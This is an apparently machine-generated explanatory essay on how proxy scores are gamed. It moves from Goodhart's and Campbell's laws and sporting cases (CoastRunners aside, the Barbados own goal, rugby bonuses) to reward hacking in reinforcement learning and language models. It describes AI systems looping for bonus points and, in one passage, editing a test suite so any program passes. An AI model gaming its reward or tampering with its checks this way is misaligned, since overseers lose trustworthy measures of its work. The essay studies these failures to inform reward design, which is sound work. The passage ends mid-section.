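# How proxy scores are gamed in sport, games and trained AI systems

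## Scores, goals and Goodhart's law

Gaming a score means raising it without achieving what people take it to indicate. Athletes do it with points, ratings and league positions, and schools and police forces do it with official statistics. It also happens in machine learning, where researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming. In all these settings, someone wants a result that is hard to observe directly, so they reward a number that usually correlates with it.

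In cricket, a batter's average is the number of runs he has scored divided by the number of times he has been out. Suppose a batter has 1,000 runs from 25 dismissals, an average of 40, and his side needs 60 runs from the last 36 balls, which calls for big, risky shots. He plays safely instead, makes 20 runs from 24 balls and is still batting when his side loses. His average rises to 40.8. If he had swung hard and got out for the same 20 runs, his average would have fallen to 39.2, even though swinging hard would have given his side a better chance of winning.

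The *target* is what the organiser or designer wants, here for the side to win. The *proxy* is the measured quantity that is rewarded instead, here the batting average, if the selectors go by averages. The *scorer* is whatever computes the proxy, such as a referee, a points table, a rating formula or a suite of automatic tests. *Gaming* is raising the proxy, within the written rules, by behaviour that does not serve the target. The batter gamed the average without breaking any law of cricket, and the scorebook is accurate. How much gaming to expect depends on *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard and how widely a contestant or a training process searches for a higher proxy.

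### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the quantity of money. Cash and deposits can be added up in several ways, and each bank chose the total that had tracked national income most steadily. Britain adopted this approach in 1971, and Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, later called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). In *Goodhart's law* (2018), available on a central-banking blog, he recalls that many of the old relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdown seemed worst for exactly the totals that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse"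 once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and had only limited observation to back it.

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law concerns genuine relationships that depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. For example, selectors may learn a good deal from batting averages about who wins matches, as long as no batter is playing to raise his own average.

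Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate their programmes, had more evidence and a darker view. Campbell (2011), a reprint of a 1976 paper, contains two "pessimistic laws". The more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more people will try to corrupt the number, and the more the number will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell illustrates both with American police forces that were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Some officers corrupted the number by failing to record complaints they had not solved. The pressure also corrupted the justice process, because burglars caught in the act could get lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which they had probably not committed.

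Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In one anecdote, private contractors in Texarkana were paid to teach disadvantaged children, with fees that depended on the children's gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, and replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. Campbell also reports rumours of programmes that arranged for pupils to do badly on the opening test so that the later gain would look bigger.

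The popular wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It dates from 1997, according to Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart*. Strathern was writing about the auditing of British universities in *'Improving ratings'*, which its publisher put online in 2009. She was responding to Keith Hoskin, who had published nearly the same idea a year before she did.

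People quote the three as if they were interchangeable, and they aren't. Goodhart made a prediction about a correlation, one that could come true without anyone behaving badly. Campbell made a claim about people under pressure, and added that the activity itself suffers as well as the statistics. Strathern's sentence covers only the quality of the measure: a degree class that every student expects to get no longer tells the students apart. It is also the most sweeping of the three, since it leaves out how much pressure there is and what the measure is for. (Her "target" is the number people aim at, which is the proxy in the vocabulary above.)

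Campbell's version is the most useful for sport, because a contest can get worse while its points table remains accurate. Goodhart's later account adds that an authority that has set a target wants to report success, so it may hesitate to intervene when it notices someone manipulating the result. This may apply to sports organisers too.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that break the relationship between a metric and its goal. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrates each with an example from basketball. The paper uses G for the goal and M for the metric, and describes a hypothetical "regulator" who keeps only the cases in which M is above some threshold.

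The *regressional* variant requires only noise. Let M = G + noise. Selecting for high M selects partly for ability and partly for luck, so the chosen cases have, on average, less G than their M suggests. If ability and noise are both normally distributed and the noise averages zero, a player's true lead over the average is expected to be only a fraction of his measured lead. That fraction is the variance of ability divided by the sum of the variances of ability and noise. With equal variances, someone who measures 20 points above the average is expected to be 10 points above it. In basketball, a club that drafts on height alone will take a random seven-footer over a better player who is six foot three.

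*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the regressional variant as the easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the right discount. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both can be right, because the discount corrects the estimate but doesn't make the metric more exact. A reply to the original post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, denies that the regressional case is Goodhart's law at all. This objection has some merit. However strictly a club selects for height, tall people are still better at basketball on average, so no regularity has collapsed, and Garrabrant's own advice for the purely regressional case is to keep picking the highest value of the proxy.

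In the *extremal* variant the regularity does collapse, because selection moves into a range where nobody had checked the relationship. The rule that people inferred from ordinary cases may have been too simple, like a straight line drawn through the flat part of a curve. Or the relationship itself may change past some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play. The change can come with little or no warning, so *Embedded Agency* considers this variant harder to anticipate than the regressional kind.

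In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between the measure and the goal. Harm is more likely when the tail is long, meaning that huge discrepancies are uncommon but not negligible.

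The *causal* variant occurs when somebody changes the proxy instead of selecting on it. Someone makes this mistake if they notice that good basketball players are tall and take up basketball to grow taller. Garrabrant's test is whether the problem goes away when one only looks for cases with a high proxy value and does nothing to produce them. Manheim and Garrabrant also include "metric manipulation" in this variant, where somebody sets the metric directly, like a teacher who changes the grades.

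The *adversarial* variant requires a second party with its own goals. Aspiring professionals, for example, may lie about their height because they know clubs look at it. Sometimes the second party wanted something different all along, and sometimes the reward changes what it wants. In the second case, Manheim and Garrabrant write the new goal as the old goal plus the regulator's metric. They call this the cobra effect, after a story, possibly a legend, in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them. Similarly, a scoring bonus makes a footballer want to score as well as win, and when the two conflict, the size of the bonus matters.

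Garrabrant considers the adversarial mechanism the main one behind Goodhart's original remark, and it surely covers most gaming of scores in sport. However, it usually works through one of the other three mechanisms. For example, a contestant who studies the scoring rules is often looking for a case the organisers never examined, which is the extremal variant pursued deliberately.

### The layers of a competition

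In a football league, "winning", the target discussed so far, consists of several targets, each a means to the next. Goals decide matches, match results earn league points, and the points determine the table. The table decides who qualifies for the next competition or receives prize money. The organisers intend all this to serve the sport's purpose, which presumably includes finding the best team and giving people a contest worth watching.

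| Layer | Proxy for | Where the two can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Goals or other event points | Match result | A fifth goal in a won match changes nothing about the result |
| Match result | Table position | The value of a draw depends on how many points the league gives for a win |
| Table position | Qualification or prize | If two teams go through, third place earns no more than last |
| Qualification or prize | Purpose of the sport | The best route to the prize may include a match that a team prefers not to win |

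A football team's points are only loosely tied to its goals. If a win earns three points, a team that wins 5–0 and then loses 1–0 twice has three points, despite scoring five goals and conceding two. A team that wins 1–0 twice and loses 5–0 has six points, despite scoring two goals and conceding five. The table also depends on how many points a win earns. A team that draws all twenty of its matches finishes level with one that wins ten and loses ten if a win earns two points, but ten points behind if a win earns three, even though the match results are the same.

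Target and proxy are therefore relative terms. Goals are a proxy for the match result, which is itself a proxy for position in the table. A team that loses its last group match on purpose, because second place brings an easier opponent, fails at one layer to do well at a higher one. Its manager may call this good planning and spectators may call it fraud, because they disagree about what the target is, not about what happened in the match. Nobody can score the top layer, which is whether the crowd saw a real contest, so organisers have to reward the layers below it.

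### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error, guided only by numbers. At each step the program receives a *state*, which describes its current situation, such as the position on a board or the place and speed of a car on a track. The program takes an *action*, and the environment returns a *reward*, which is a single number, and a new state. The cycle then repeats.

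Training aims to maximize the *return*, the sum of the rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less. If the rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. A reward of 100 that is fifty steps away is worth about 60 now if γ is 0.99, but only about 8 if γ is 0.95. A low discount factor can therefore make the reward for reaching a distant finish line worth less than a trivial reward available sooner.

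The *policy* is the rule the system learns in training for choosing its next action. Training repeatedly adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. The designer's target affects this process only through the reward. In sport, the reward is the points from an event, the return is something like a season's total, and the policy is a style of play developed around them.

Language models fit the same scheme, with the prompt as the state and the model's answer as the action. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes the three usual scorers. A *reward model* is a second network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. An AI judge rates answers in place of people, and an automatic check tests them directly, for example by running a program against a set of tests. Each scorer reduces a complicated goal to one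 number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score.

*Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between the reward used in training and the designer's target. Wang and colleagues call a reward misspecified if it doesn't rank the possible outputs in the same order as the true objective. A reward that scores a worse answer above a better one is therefore misspecified, but doubling every reward is harmless because it preserves the order.

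When outcomes depend on chance, the sizes of rewards matter as well as their order. In football, a win can be worth two points or three, and both rules rank a win above a draw and a draw above a defeat. Suppose a team can choose between a certain draw, worth one point, and an attacking gamble with a 40 per cent chance of winning and a 60 per cent chance of losing. The gamble is worth 0.8 points on average under the two-point rule and 1.2 under the three-point rule, so the team should play for the draw under the first and attack under the second. Reinforcement learning maximises an expected total, so a designer can rank every outcome correctly and still train the wrong behaviour by getting the sizes of the rewards wrong.

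A misspecified reward may do no harm for a long time. Wang and colleagues point out that a high proxy reward goes along with real quality early in training. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the scorer's training data, where the score depends on superficial features. This is another case of the extremal variant. *Reward hacking* occurs when a trained system obtains high reward while failing the target, as a boat-racing agent did by circling for bonus points instead of finishing the course.

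### Gaming, cheating and tampering

Undeserved scores can also come from cheating or tampering. The cautious batter's 20 runs were real, and the rules allow a batter to score slowly. A sprinter on a banned drug also really runs the recorded time, but she is cheating because she has broken a rule. *Tampering* is raising the proxy by altering the scorer, its inputs or its records, for example by bribing the referee or changing the scorecard after the match. In sport, tampering nearly always breaks a rule too, but it also makes the record false.

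Campbell's cases sort fairly well on this basis. Police officers who left complaints out of the books were tampering with the records, and a burglar who confessed to somebody else's burglary was giving the scorer a false input. The Texarkana contractors are harder to place. Their pupils did give the right answers, and the contractors read the contract as requiring nothing else, but most people still thought their conduct scandalous. When Campbell wrote, people were still debating whether it was acceptable to tutor children on similar items from other tests. Asking whether the record describes what happened gives a more stable distinction than asking whether something is gaming or cheating, because that line moves whenever somebody rewrites the rules.

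That question also carries over better to trained systems. Unless the designers add written instructions, a training environment has no rules apart from its own code, so there is often no rule for a policy to break, but tampering is still possible. Wang and colleagues count tampering, such as rewriting tests or exploiting logs, as a form of reward hacking, but they put it on a separate level from cases where a system pads its answers because the scorer favours length. A coding system that writes a program to suit only the inputs in a test suite is gaming the suite, and one that edits the suite so that any program passes is tampering with it. If both get full marks, they receive the same reward, and training will strengthen either habit.

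## Points for intermediate events that can be collected without winning

### The CoastRunners experiment

The boat-racing agent mentioned above was playing CoastRunners, a computer game in which several boats race round a course. OpenAI was using the game to try out Universe, its software for training and measuring AI agents. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described what happened in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016). Most people take the goal of CoastRunners to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress round the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the informal goal, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

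The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its circle to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track, it scored 20 per cent more than human players on average, and more than anyone could score by completing the course in the normal way.

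The comparison with a normal race is more informative than the one with human players. The agent's 20 per cent lead over people might only mean that they were trying to win the race while it was collecting targets, and the post doesn't specify how many people played or what they were trying to do. But if no normal race can score as high as the agent did in the lagoon, the training worked. The agent had found a policy that earned more reward than finishing, so a stronger learning algorithm would not be expected to send the boat to the finish line. The agent also didn't tamper with the game, since it hit every target that the game counted.

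DeepMind (2020) explains the CoastRunners result as a case of *reward shaping*, which means giving an agent rewards on the way to a solution as well as for the outcome. That description doesn't quite fit, because OpenAI's account mentions no reward for the outcome. The target points seem to have been the agent's only reward.

### The arithmetic of a loop

A reward for finishing might not have helped anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a target pays 1 and the boat can hit one every three steps for as long as it likes. The finish line is 20 steps away, pays 10 and ends the game. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, a reward that is t steps away is worth 0.99ᵗ of its face value, so finishing is worth

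10 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 8.2.

The loop pays 1 after three steps, 1 after six, 1 after nine and so on. Each payment is worth 0.99³ times the one before, which makes the total a geometric series:

0.99³ + 0.99⁶ + 0.99⁹ + … = 0.99³ / (1 − 0.99³) ≈ 32.7.

Circling therefore scores four times as much as finishing. It pulls ahead at the tenth target, after only 30 steps.

The designer could increase the reward for finishing. To beat the loop, that reward has to be about 40 when the agent is 20 steps from the finish, and about 89 when it is 100 steps away. To set it correctly, the designer would need to know the highest-scoring loop in the game and how far it is from the finish. OpenAI's researchers evidently didn't know about the lagoon until the agent found it.

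Changing the discount factor doesn't help either, because with these rewards there is no value at which finishing is the better choice. A more patient agent values the finish more, but its value for an endless supply of targets rises further. With γ at 0.999, finishing is worth 9.8 and circling about 333. With γ at 0.95, the figures are 3.6 and 6.0, which is about as close as they get.

Limiting the supply of points works. If each of the three targets stayed down after the first hit, the whole lagoon would be worth about 2.8, and the boat would do best by finishing, perhaps after hitting the targets.

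### A bicycle and a footballer

Reinforcement learning researchers had met the same problem almost twenty years earlier. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Randløv (1998) describes the simulation for a general reader in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Danish for "How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). At each step the agent received the lean of the bicycle, the angle of the handlebars and how fast both were changing, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight. Its only feedback was a punishment for falling over, and it fell about 500 times before it could balance.

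A punishment for falling teaches the agent to balance but not where to go, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for riding the bicycle towards a distant goal. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote their account of the first attempts, in which they "did not punish [the agent] for driving away from" the goal. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It collected reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

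Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, another set of lecture slides, instead attributes the circling to a bonus for staying upright. Such a bonus could also produce circles if turning towards the goal risked a fall, but the original explanation is a more specific mistake in the reward, which counted movement in one direction and ignored movement in the other.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a much smaller loop of the same kind, in which a football-playing robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate. It credits the report to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, presents the behaviour only as something an agent might do. The case is therefore less well documented than the bicycle, though the mechanism is plausible. Rewarding contact seems sensible because a team can't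 score without the ball, but a robot can make and break contact many times in the time it would take to score.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell asked which bonuses a designer can add without changing the best policy. Klassen's slides illustrate their answer with four positions in a row and a goal beyond the last one. Each move between positions scores −1, and the move into the goal scores 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A step forward now scores 2 and a step back scores −1, so an agent that steps back and forth gains 1 every two moves. Without discounting or a time limit, it will eventually collect more points than reaching the goal would give.

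The designer can fix this by subtracting 3 points for every move away from the goal. A step back then loses 4 points in total, and moving back and forth loses 2 points every two moves, as it did under the original scoring.

In general, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which represents how promising that state is. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) compares the potential to a topography, with promising states on high ground. The bonus for a move is the change in height, so a downhill move earns a penalty. An agent that returns to its starting state has climbed exactly as far as it has descended, so its bonuses and penalties cancel. Randløv and Alstrøm in effect rewarded the climbs without penalizing the descents.

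Discounting complicates this a little, because later bonuses count for less. The bonus for moving from s to the next state s′ therefore has to be

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The discounted total of its three bonuses is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

Multiplying out, the first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The terms in Φ(s₂) cancel in the same way, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Mathematicians call this telescoping. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, write out the general version, in which the total after T steps is

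γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Only the first and last states remain, and the route between them has dropped out.

For a loop of L steps that returns to s₀, the bonuses add up to (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s₀). This is zero without discounting. With discounting, it is a small loss if the potential is positive and a small gain if it is negative. The agent can't exploit that gain, because its bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever it does. If it circles forever, γᵀ approaches zero as the number of steps T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). If it goes to the goal, the total is the same because the designer sets the potential there to zero.

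So the bonus changes every policy's expected return from a given start by the same constant, and the best policy remains the best. Klassen adds that nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal, which matters because training seldom finds the exact optimum.

For example, suppose the football robot's potential is 1 when it is touching the ball and 0 when it isn't, with γ at 0.99. Making contact earns a bonus of 0.99. Breaking contact one step later brings a penalty of 1, which discounting reduces to 0.99. The two cancel, so the robot gains no total bonus by vibrating against the ball, however long it continues.

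Parr also explains the converse, that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in some environment. A designer who knows the environment well may still be able to use such a bonus without changing the best policy, but there is no general guarantee.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested both kinds of bonus on agents that had to cross a nine-by-nine grid through the only gap in a line of wall or lava. The agents could see only a small area around them and had 324 steps. One bonus rewarded every reduction in the straight-line distance to the goal and did not penalise increases, as in the bicycle experiment. An agent could therefore collect it repeatedly by moving back and forth between two squares, with each round trip taking six actions, including turns. The researchers calculated that doing this for ever would earn about 2.0, comparable with the return from reaching the goal.

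None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task, and in tests they went in loops in nearly every episode. On the version with a wall, all ten agents trained without a bonus learned the task, as did all ten trained with a potential-based bonus built from the same straight-line distance. This suggests that the form of the bonus caused the failures.

### What the theorem does not cover

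The theorem guarantees that a potential-based bonus won't change which strategy is best under the original reward, even if that reward is a bad one. If OpenAI had added such a bonus for progress round the course, circling in the lagoon would still have been better than finishing, because the game would still have given points for the targets. To fix CoastRunners this way, a designer would have to base the original reward on finishing and use the targets only as a potential. The potential could be, for example, the number of targets currently knocked down, so that the agent would lose a point whenever a target reappeared.

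The theorem also covers only the best policy, not how quickly an agent will learn or whether it will learn at all. Wiewiora showed that potential-based shaping is equivalent to using the potential as the agent's initial estimate of each state's value. That estimate can mislead the agent, for example when the potential is based on straight-line distance to the goal and a wall is in the way.

In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task, agents with the wider of two fields of view ended with a success rate of 76 per cent without a bonus, 93 per cent when the bonus's potential used the shortest walkable route, and 61 per cent when it used the straight line. On the researchers' main measure, which also counts how early success comes, the gain from the shortest route was only just statistically significant for these agents, though it was clearer for agents with a narrower view. The apparent harm from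 the straight line could have been chance. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on safety in reinforcement learning, includes a test in which potential-based shaping made learning slightly unstable and the final policy suboptimal.

An agent may also behave worse while it is still learning. The potential has to be zero wherever an episode ends, and in the lava task it was negative everywhere else. Falling into the lava therefore raised the potential to zero, and the agent received the whole increase as a bonus in one step. Halfway along the route, that bonus was about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The bonuses add up to the same total whether the episode ends in the lava or at the goal, so a fully trained agent has no reason to jump in. But in the first 500,000 steps of training with the wider view, 53 per cent of episodes ended in lava with the straight-line potential,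 compared with 23 per cent with no bonus. These falls do no damage in a simulation, but they would on a real robot.

Time limits leave another small gap, because the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains when an agent runs out of time before reaching the goal. With γ = 0.99, γᵀ is only about 0.04 after 324 steps, but it is larger in shorter episodes.

In the wall task with the narrower view, three of the ten agents with the shortest-route potential looped until time ran out and never learned the task, although every agent without a bonus learned it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the agents looped because they received a small bonus for each step spent far from the goal. They shifted the potential so that it penalized standing still, but two of ten agents still failed, and the failure remains unexplained. The experiments covered only two small tasks and one set of training settings, so the exact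 failure rates may not carry over to other problems. The loops are still a good reason to check what an agent has learned, even when the theorem applies.

A version of the theorem also covers competitions, where each player has their own reward. According to *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Devlin and Kudenko proved that potential-based bonuses preserve the Nash equilibria of a game with several agents, where no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. This holds even if the potential changes over time. Sports, however, rarely deduct points when a player undoes the progress that earned them.

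### Shooting at the wrong basket

In basketball, a player gets a rebound by catching the ball after a missed shot. A player who reaches ten in three categories in one game, usually points, assists and rebounds, has a triple-double. With seconds left in a March 2003 game against the Utah Jazz, which the Cleveland Cavaliers won 122–95, Cleveland's Ricky Davis had 28 points, 12 assists and nine rebounds. He needed one more rebound for the first triple-double of his career, so he turned to the basket his own team was defending, intending to miss a shot and catch the ball.

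Davis's attempt failed. Los Angeles Times' *Davis Is Fined by Cavaliers for Stat Stunt* explains that NBA rules credit neither the shot nor the rebound in such a case. It isn't clear whether he got the shot away. One Deseret News match report says the ball hit the rim with two seconds left, but another says a Utah player, DeShawn Stevenson, fouled Davis before he could shoot. Cleveland fined Davis an undisclosed sum.

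A rebound normally shows that a player has won the ball for his side. Davis's side already had the ball when he shot at his own basket, so at best he could recover the possession he had given up. This is a loop like the bicycle's, because a player is credited with a rebound for gaining possession but loses none for giving it up. A missed shot at the right basket would at least have lowered his shooting percentage. If the statisticians had recorded his net effect on possession, the manoeuvre would have earned him nothing, even without a special rule against it.

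The NBA's rule blocks this way of getting a triple-double but does not make one less attractive. A little over a year later, the local news site AccessWDUN reported an apology from another player, Bob Sura, and described him as the latest in a growing list of players and coaches who had tried to pad individual statistics.

### Bonus points in rugby

Rugby union's bonus points are a more encouraging example. In Super Rugby, a competition between professional teams in the southern hemisphere, a win earns four league points. A team earns one bonus point for scoring at least four tries (grounding the ball beyond the opponents' goal line) and another for losing by seven points or fewer. The Conversation's *If you want to know how bonus schemes can come unstuck* explains that the losing bonus exists because one more converted try, worth seven points, would have changed the result. The try bonus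 is meant to encourage attacking play, which organisers believe spectators enjoy.

Lenten and Winchester (2015), in *Secondary Behavioural Incentives*, found that teams scored significantly more tries late in matches when one more would earn the try bonus, but only when the result was probably already decided. Kendall and Lenten (2016), in *When Sports Rules Go Awry*, note that the analysis covered the last eight minutes and that administrators welcomed the change in play. The bonus is one of the few successes in their paper, which is mostly about sports rules that had unintended consequences.

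The size of the bonus helps to explain why teams did not pursue it in close matches. Suppose a team is narrowly ahead with three tries and chases a fourth. If this raises its chance of the bonus by 30 percentage points, it gains 0.3 league points on average. If the attack also raises the chance of defeat by 10 percentage points, the team loses an average of 0.4 points, or 0.3 if the defeat is narrow enough to earn a point, so at best the gain and loss cancel out. When the team is 20 points ahead with eight minutes left, the risk of defeat almost disappears, and the bonus is worth chasing.

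This can't be the whole explanation, because Davis also waited until his match was won. Once the result is settled, the secondary reward is all that players have left to pursue, and they can do so without risking the main one. It then matters whether the organisers want the event that earns it. A late try against a team that is trying to prevent it is the attacking rugby they wanted to encourage, whereas a rebound from a deliberate miss at the wrong basket benefits only the player who collects it.

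The try bonus is also capped. A team can earn it only once per match, unlike in the lagoon, where the same three targets give points indefinitely. A cap could lead teams to ease off once they reach it. In *Bonus incentives and team effort levels*, Butler, Lenten and Massey (2020) looked for this effect in an elite European competition. They found qualified evidence that teams work harder to earn a try bonus, and no fall in scoring once they had earned it.

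It is less clear that bonus points improve the sport as a whole. *Rugby World Cup*, an article on whether bonus schemes work, calls the evidence mixed and reports that average scores fell by about 15 per cent in the seasons with bonuses, possibly for other reasons. This is compatible with Lenten and Winchester's result, which concerns teams one try short of a bonus near the end of a match. Those teams may well score more even if the total across all matches falls.

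The bonus may also make the league table a worse guide to ability. Winchester (2014), in *Should bonus points be included in the Six Nations Championship?*, tested which bonuses are associated with team strength. The association was strong for the narrow-defeat bonus but not statistically significant for the four-try bonus. It was moderate for the bonus used in French domestic competitions, which rewards scoring at least three more tries than the opponents, and Winchester preferred the French system. The French bonus resembles potential-based shaping in that a try conceded cancels a try scored. A team that attacks recklessly and concedes as many tries as it scores can earn the four-try bonus but not the French one.

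### Rewarding only the win

The simplest way to prevent the collection of intermediate points is to reward only the final result. Randløv's article points out that somebody who knew only the rules of chess could in principle train an agent to play it by rewarding a win and punishing a defeat at the end of each game. Gerald Tesauro had already trained an agent to play backgammon in this way. It played more than a million games against itself and by 1995 was close to expert standard. In one opening position it chose a different play from the experts, and a mathematical analysis later showed that its play was better. It might not have learned that play if it had been rewarded for following expert advice.

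Such sparse rewards suit board games because a program can play against a copy of itself. However badly both copies play, one usually wins, so the program can learn from almost every game. Randløv and Alstrøm needed shaping because an untrained cyclist far from its goal may never arrive, and would then learn nothing from a reward for arriving.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by rewarding it for winning, regardless of the margin. In Go, the player with the higher final score wins, even if the lead is only half a point. When AlphaGo was ahead, it often gave up points to make its win safer, and some of these moves looked like mistakes to people who were counting the score.

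Suppose AlphaGo is ahead and can choose between two moves. The safe move wins by one point 95 per cent of the time, and the ambitious move wins by fifteen points 85 per cent of the time. Any defeat is by five points. If a win is worth 1 and a defeat −1, the safe move is worth 0.9 on average and the ambitious one 0.7, so AlphaGo should play the safe move. If the reward were the margin of points, the safe move would be worth 0.7 on average and the ambitious one 12. A program trained on that reward would play the ambitious move and lose three times as often.

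## When losing or conceding a goal pays

A program rewarded for winning single games has no reason to lose one. But in sport, a match is usually one of several that decide who qualifies, so a worse result in one can bring a better outcome overall. *Tanking* is deliberately losing, or fielding a weaker side, to gain a later advantage. One football team scored against itself because it needed a bigger win.

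### Barbados v Grenada

On 27 January 1994, Barbados played Grenada for a place in the finals of the Caribbean Cup, a tournament for national football teams. Puerto Rico, the third team in their qualifying group, had already played both its matches, and only the group winner would go through. The organisers wanted every match to have a winner. According to Kendall and Lenten, if the scores were level after 90 minutes, the teams played sudden-death extra time, in which the first goal ended the match and counted as two.

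Grenada had already profited from this rule. According to RSSSF's *Shell Caribbean Cup 1994*, a page in an archive of football results, it beat Puerto Rico 1–0 in extra time on 25 January, and the win went into the table as 2–0. (Kendall and Lenten give 25 January as the date of the Barbados match, probably by mistake.) Before the last match, the group stood like this:

| Team | Played | Points | Goal difference |
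|---|---|---|---|
| Grenada | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| Puerto Rico | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Barbados | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A win would bring Barbados level with the other two teams on three points, and goal difference would then decide the group. A one-goal win would leave Barbados with a goal difference of 0 and Grenada with +1. A two-goal win would reverse those figures, so Barbados needed to win by at least two.

Barbados led 2–0 until Grenada scored in the 83rd minute. A 2–1 win would eliminate Barbados from the tournament. It attacked for a few minutes without success, and in the 87th minute one of its defenders deliberately scored an own goal to make it 2–2. If the score stayed level, the match would go to up to 30 minutes of extra time, when a single Barbadian goal would count double and make it 4–2.

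Grenada could now qualify by scoring in either net, since a goal against Barbados would win the match and an own goal would limit the defeat to 3–2. Its players headed for their own net straight from the restart, but the Barbadians had expected this and split evenly to defend both goals. Barbados held out, then scored the winner in the 94th minute. "Our players did not even know which direction to attack," Grenada's manager, James Clarkson, complained afterwards. FIFA, football's world governing body, did not punish Barbados, and the organisers never used the rule again.

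### When the own goal was right

Let p be the chance that Barbados scores again in normal time and keeps its two-goal lead, and let q be the chance that, after an own goal, the match reaches extra time and Barbados wins it there. Barbados needs one of these to qualify, so the own goal is the better choice when q is greater than p.

Winning in extra time must mean scoring the golden goal, because winning a penalty shoot-out would probably not have been enough. In another group, French Guiana won a shoot-out after a 1–1 draw, and RSSSF's archived table seems to credit the team with only one extra goal.

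Some invented numbers show how the decision works. Suppose each team scores once every 45 minutes on average, at a steady rate. With three minutes left, the chance that Barbados scores again is

p = 1 − e^(−3/45) ≈ 6.4 per cent.

In extra time, the two teams together score once every 22.5 minutes on average, so the chance of a goal within 30 minutes is 1 − e^(−30/22.5), or about 74 per cent. Barbados scores that goal half the time, so its chance is 36.8 per cent. It must also get through the last three minutes of normal time at 2–2. If the chance of that is r, then q = 0.368r, which is greater than p when r is above about 18 per cent. On these numbers, the own goal would have been right even if Grenada had an 80 per cent chance of scoring at one end or the other.

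The timing is harder to defend. As the clock runs down, p falls towards zero, but the value of extra time stays the same. Barbados could have kept attacking and scored the own goal later, which would also have left Grenada less time to respond. The risk was that the final whistle might come first, or that Grenada might have the ball. In the last few seconds, Barbados would not have needed to estimate the teams' strengths, because a final score of 2–1 meant certain elimination and 2–2 gave it some chance.

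Grenada also had a perverse incentive before the own goal. It was losing 2–1 but had no reason to equalise, because that would have given Barbados the extra time it wanted.

### Three reasons to lose

*On the design of multi-stage tournaments when some results are carried over* (Csató, 2019) sorts such cases by what the team stands to gain. A team may lose to gain an advantage next season, or to face a probably easier opponent later in the same tournament. In other cases, the rules may mean that a team is certain to be better off with a worse result.

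Losing on purpose to get better players for next season is common in leagues where the weakest clubs choose new players first. The NBA is the best-known example. Leagues use this rule to help weak clubs, and the incentive to lose is a side effect.

The women's badminton doubles at the 2012 Olympics is an example of losing for a better draw. Before they met in the last match of Group A, a South Korean pair and a Chinese pair had each won both their matches without losing a set. The Russian and Canadian pairs had finished their matches and could no longer catch them, so both leading pairs were sure of a quarter-final. Their match would decide only which of them finished first.

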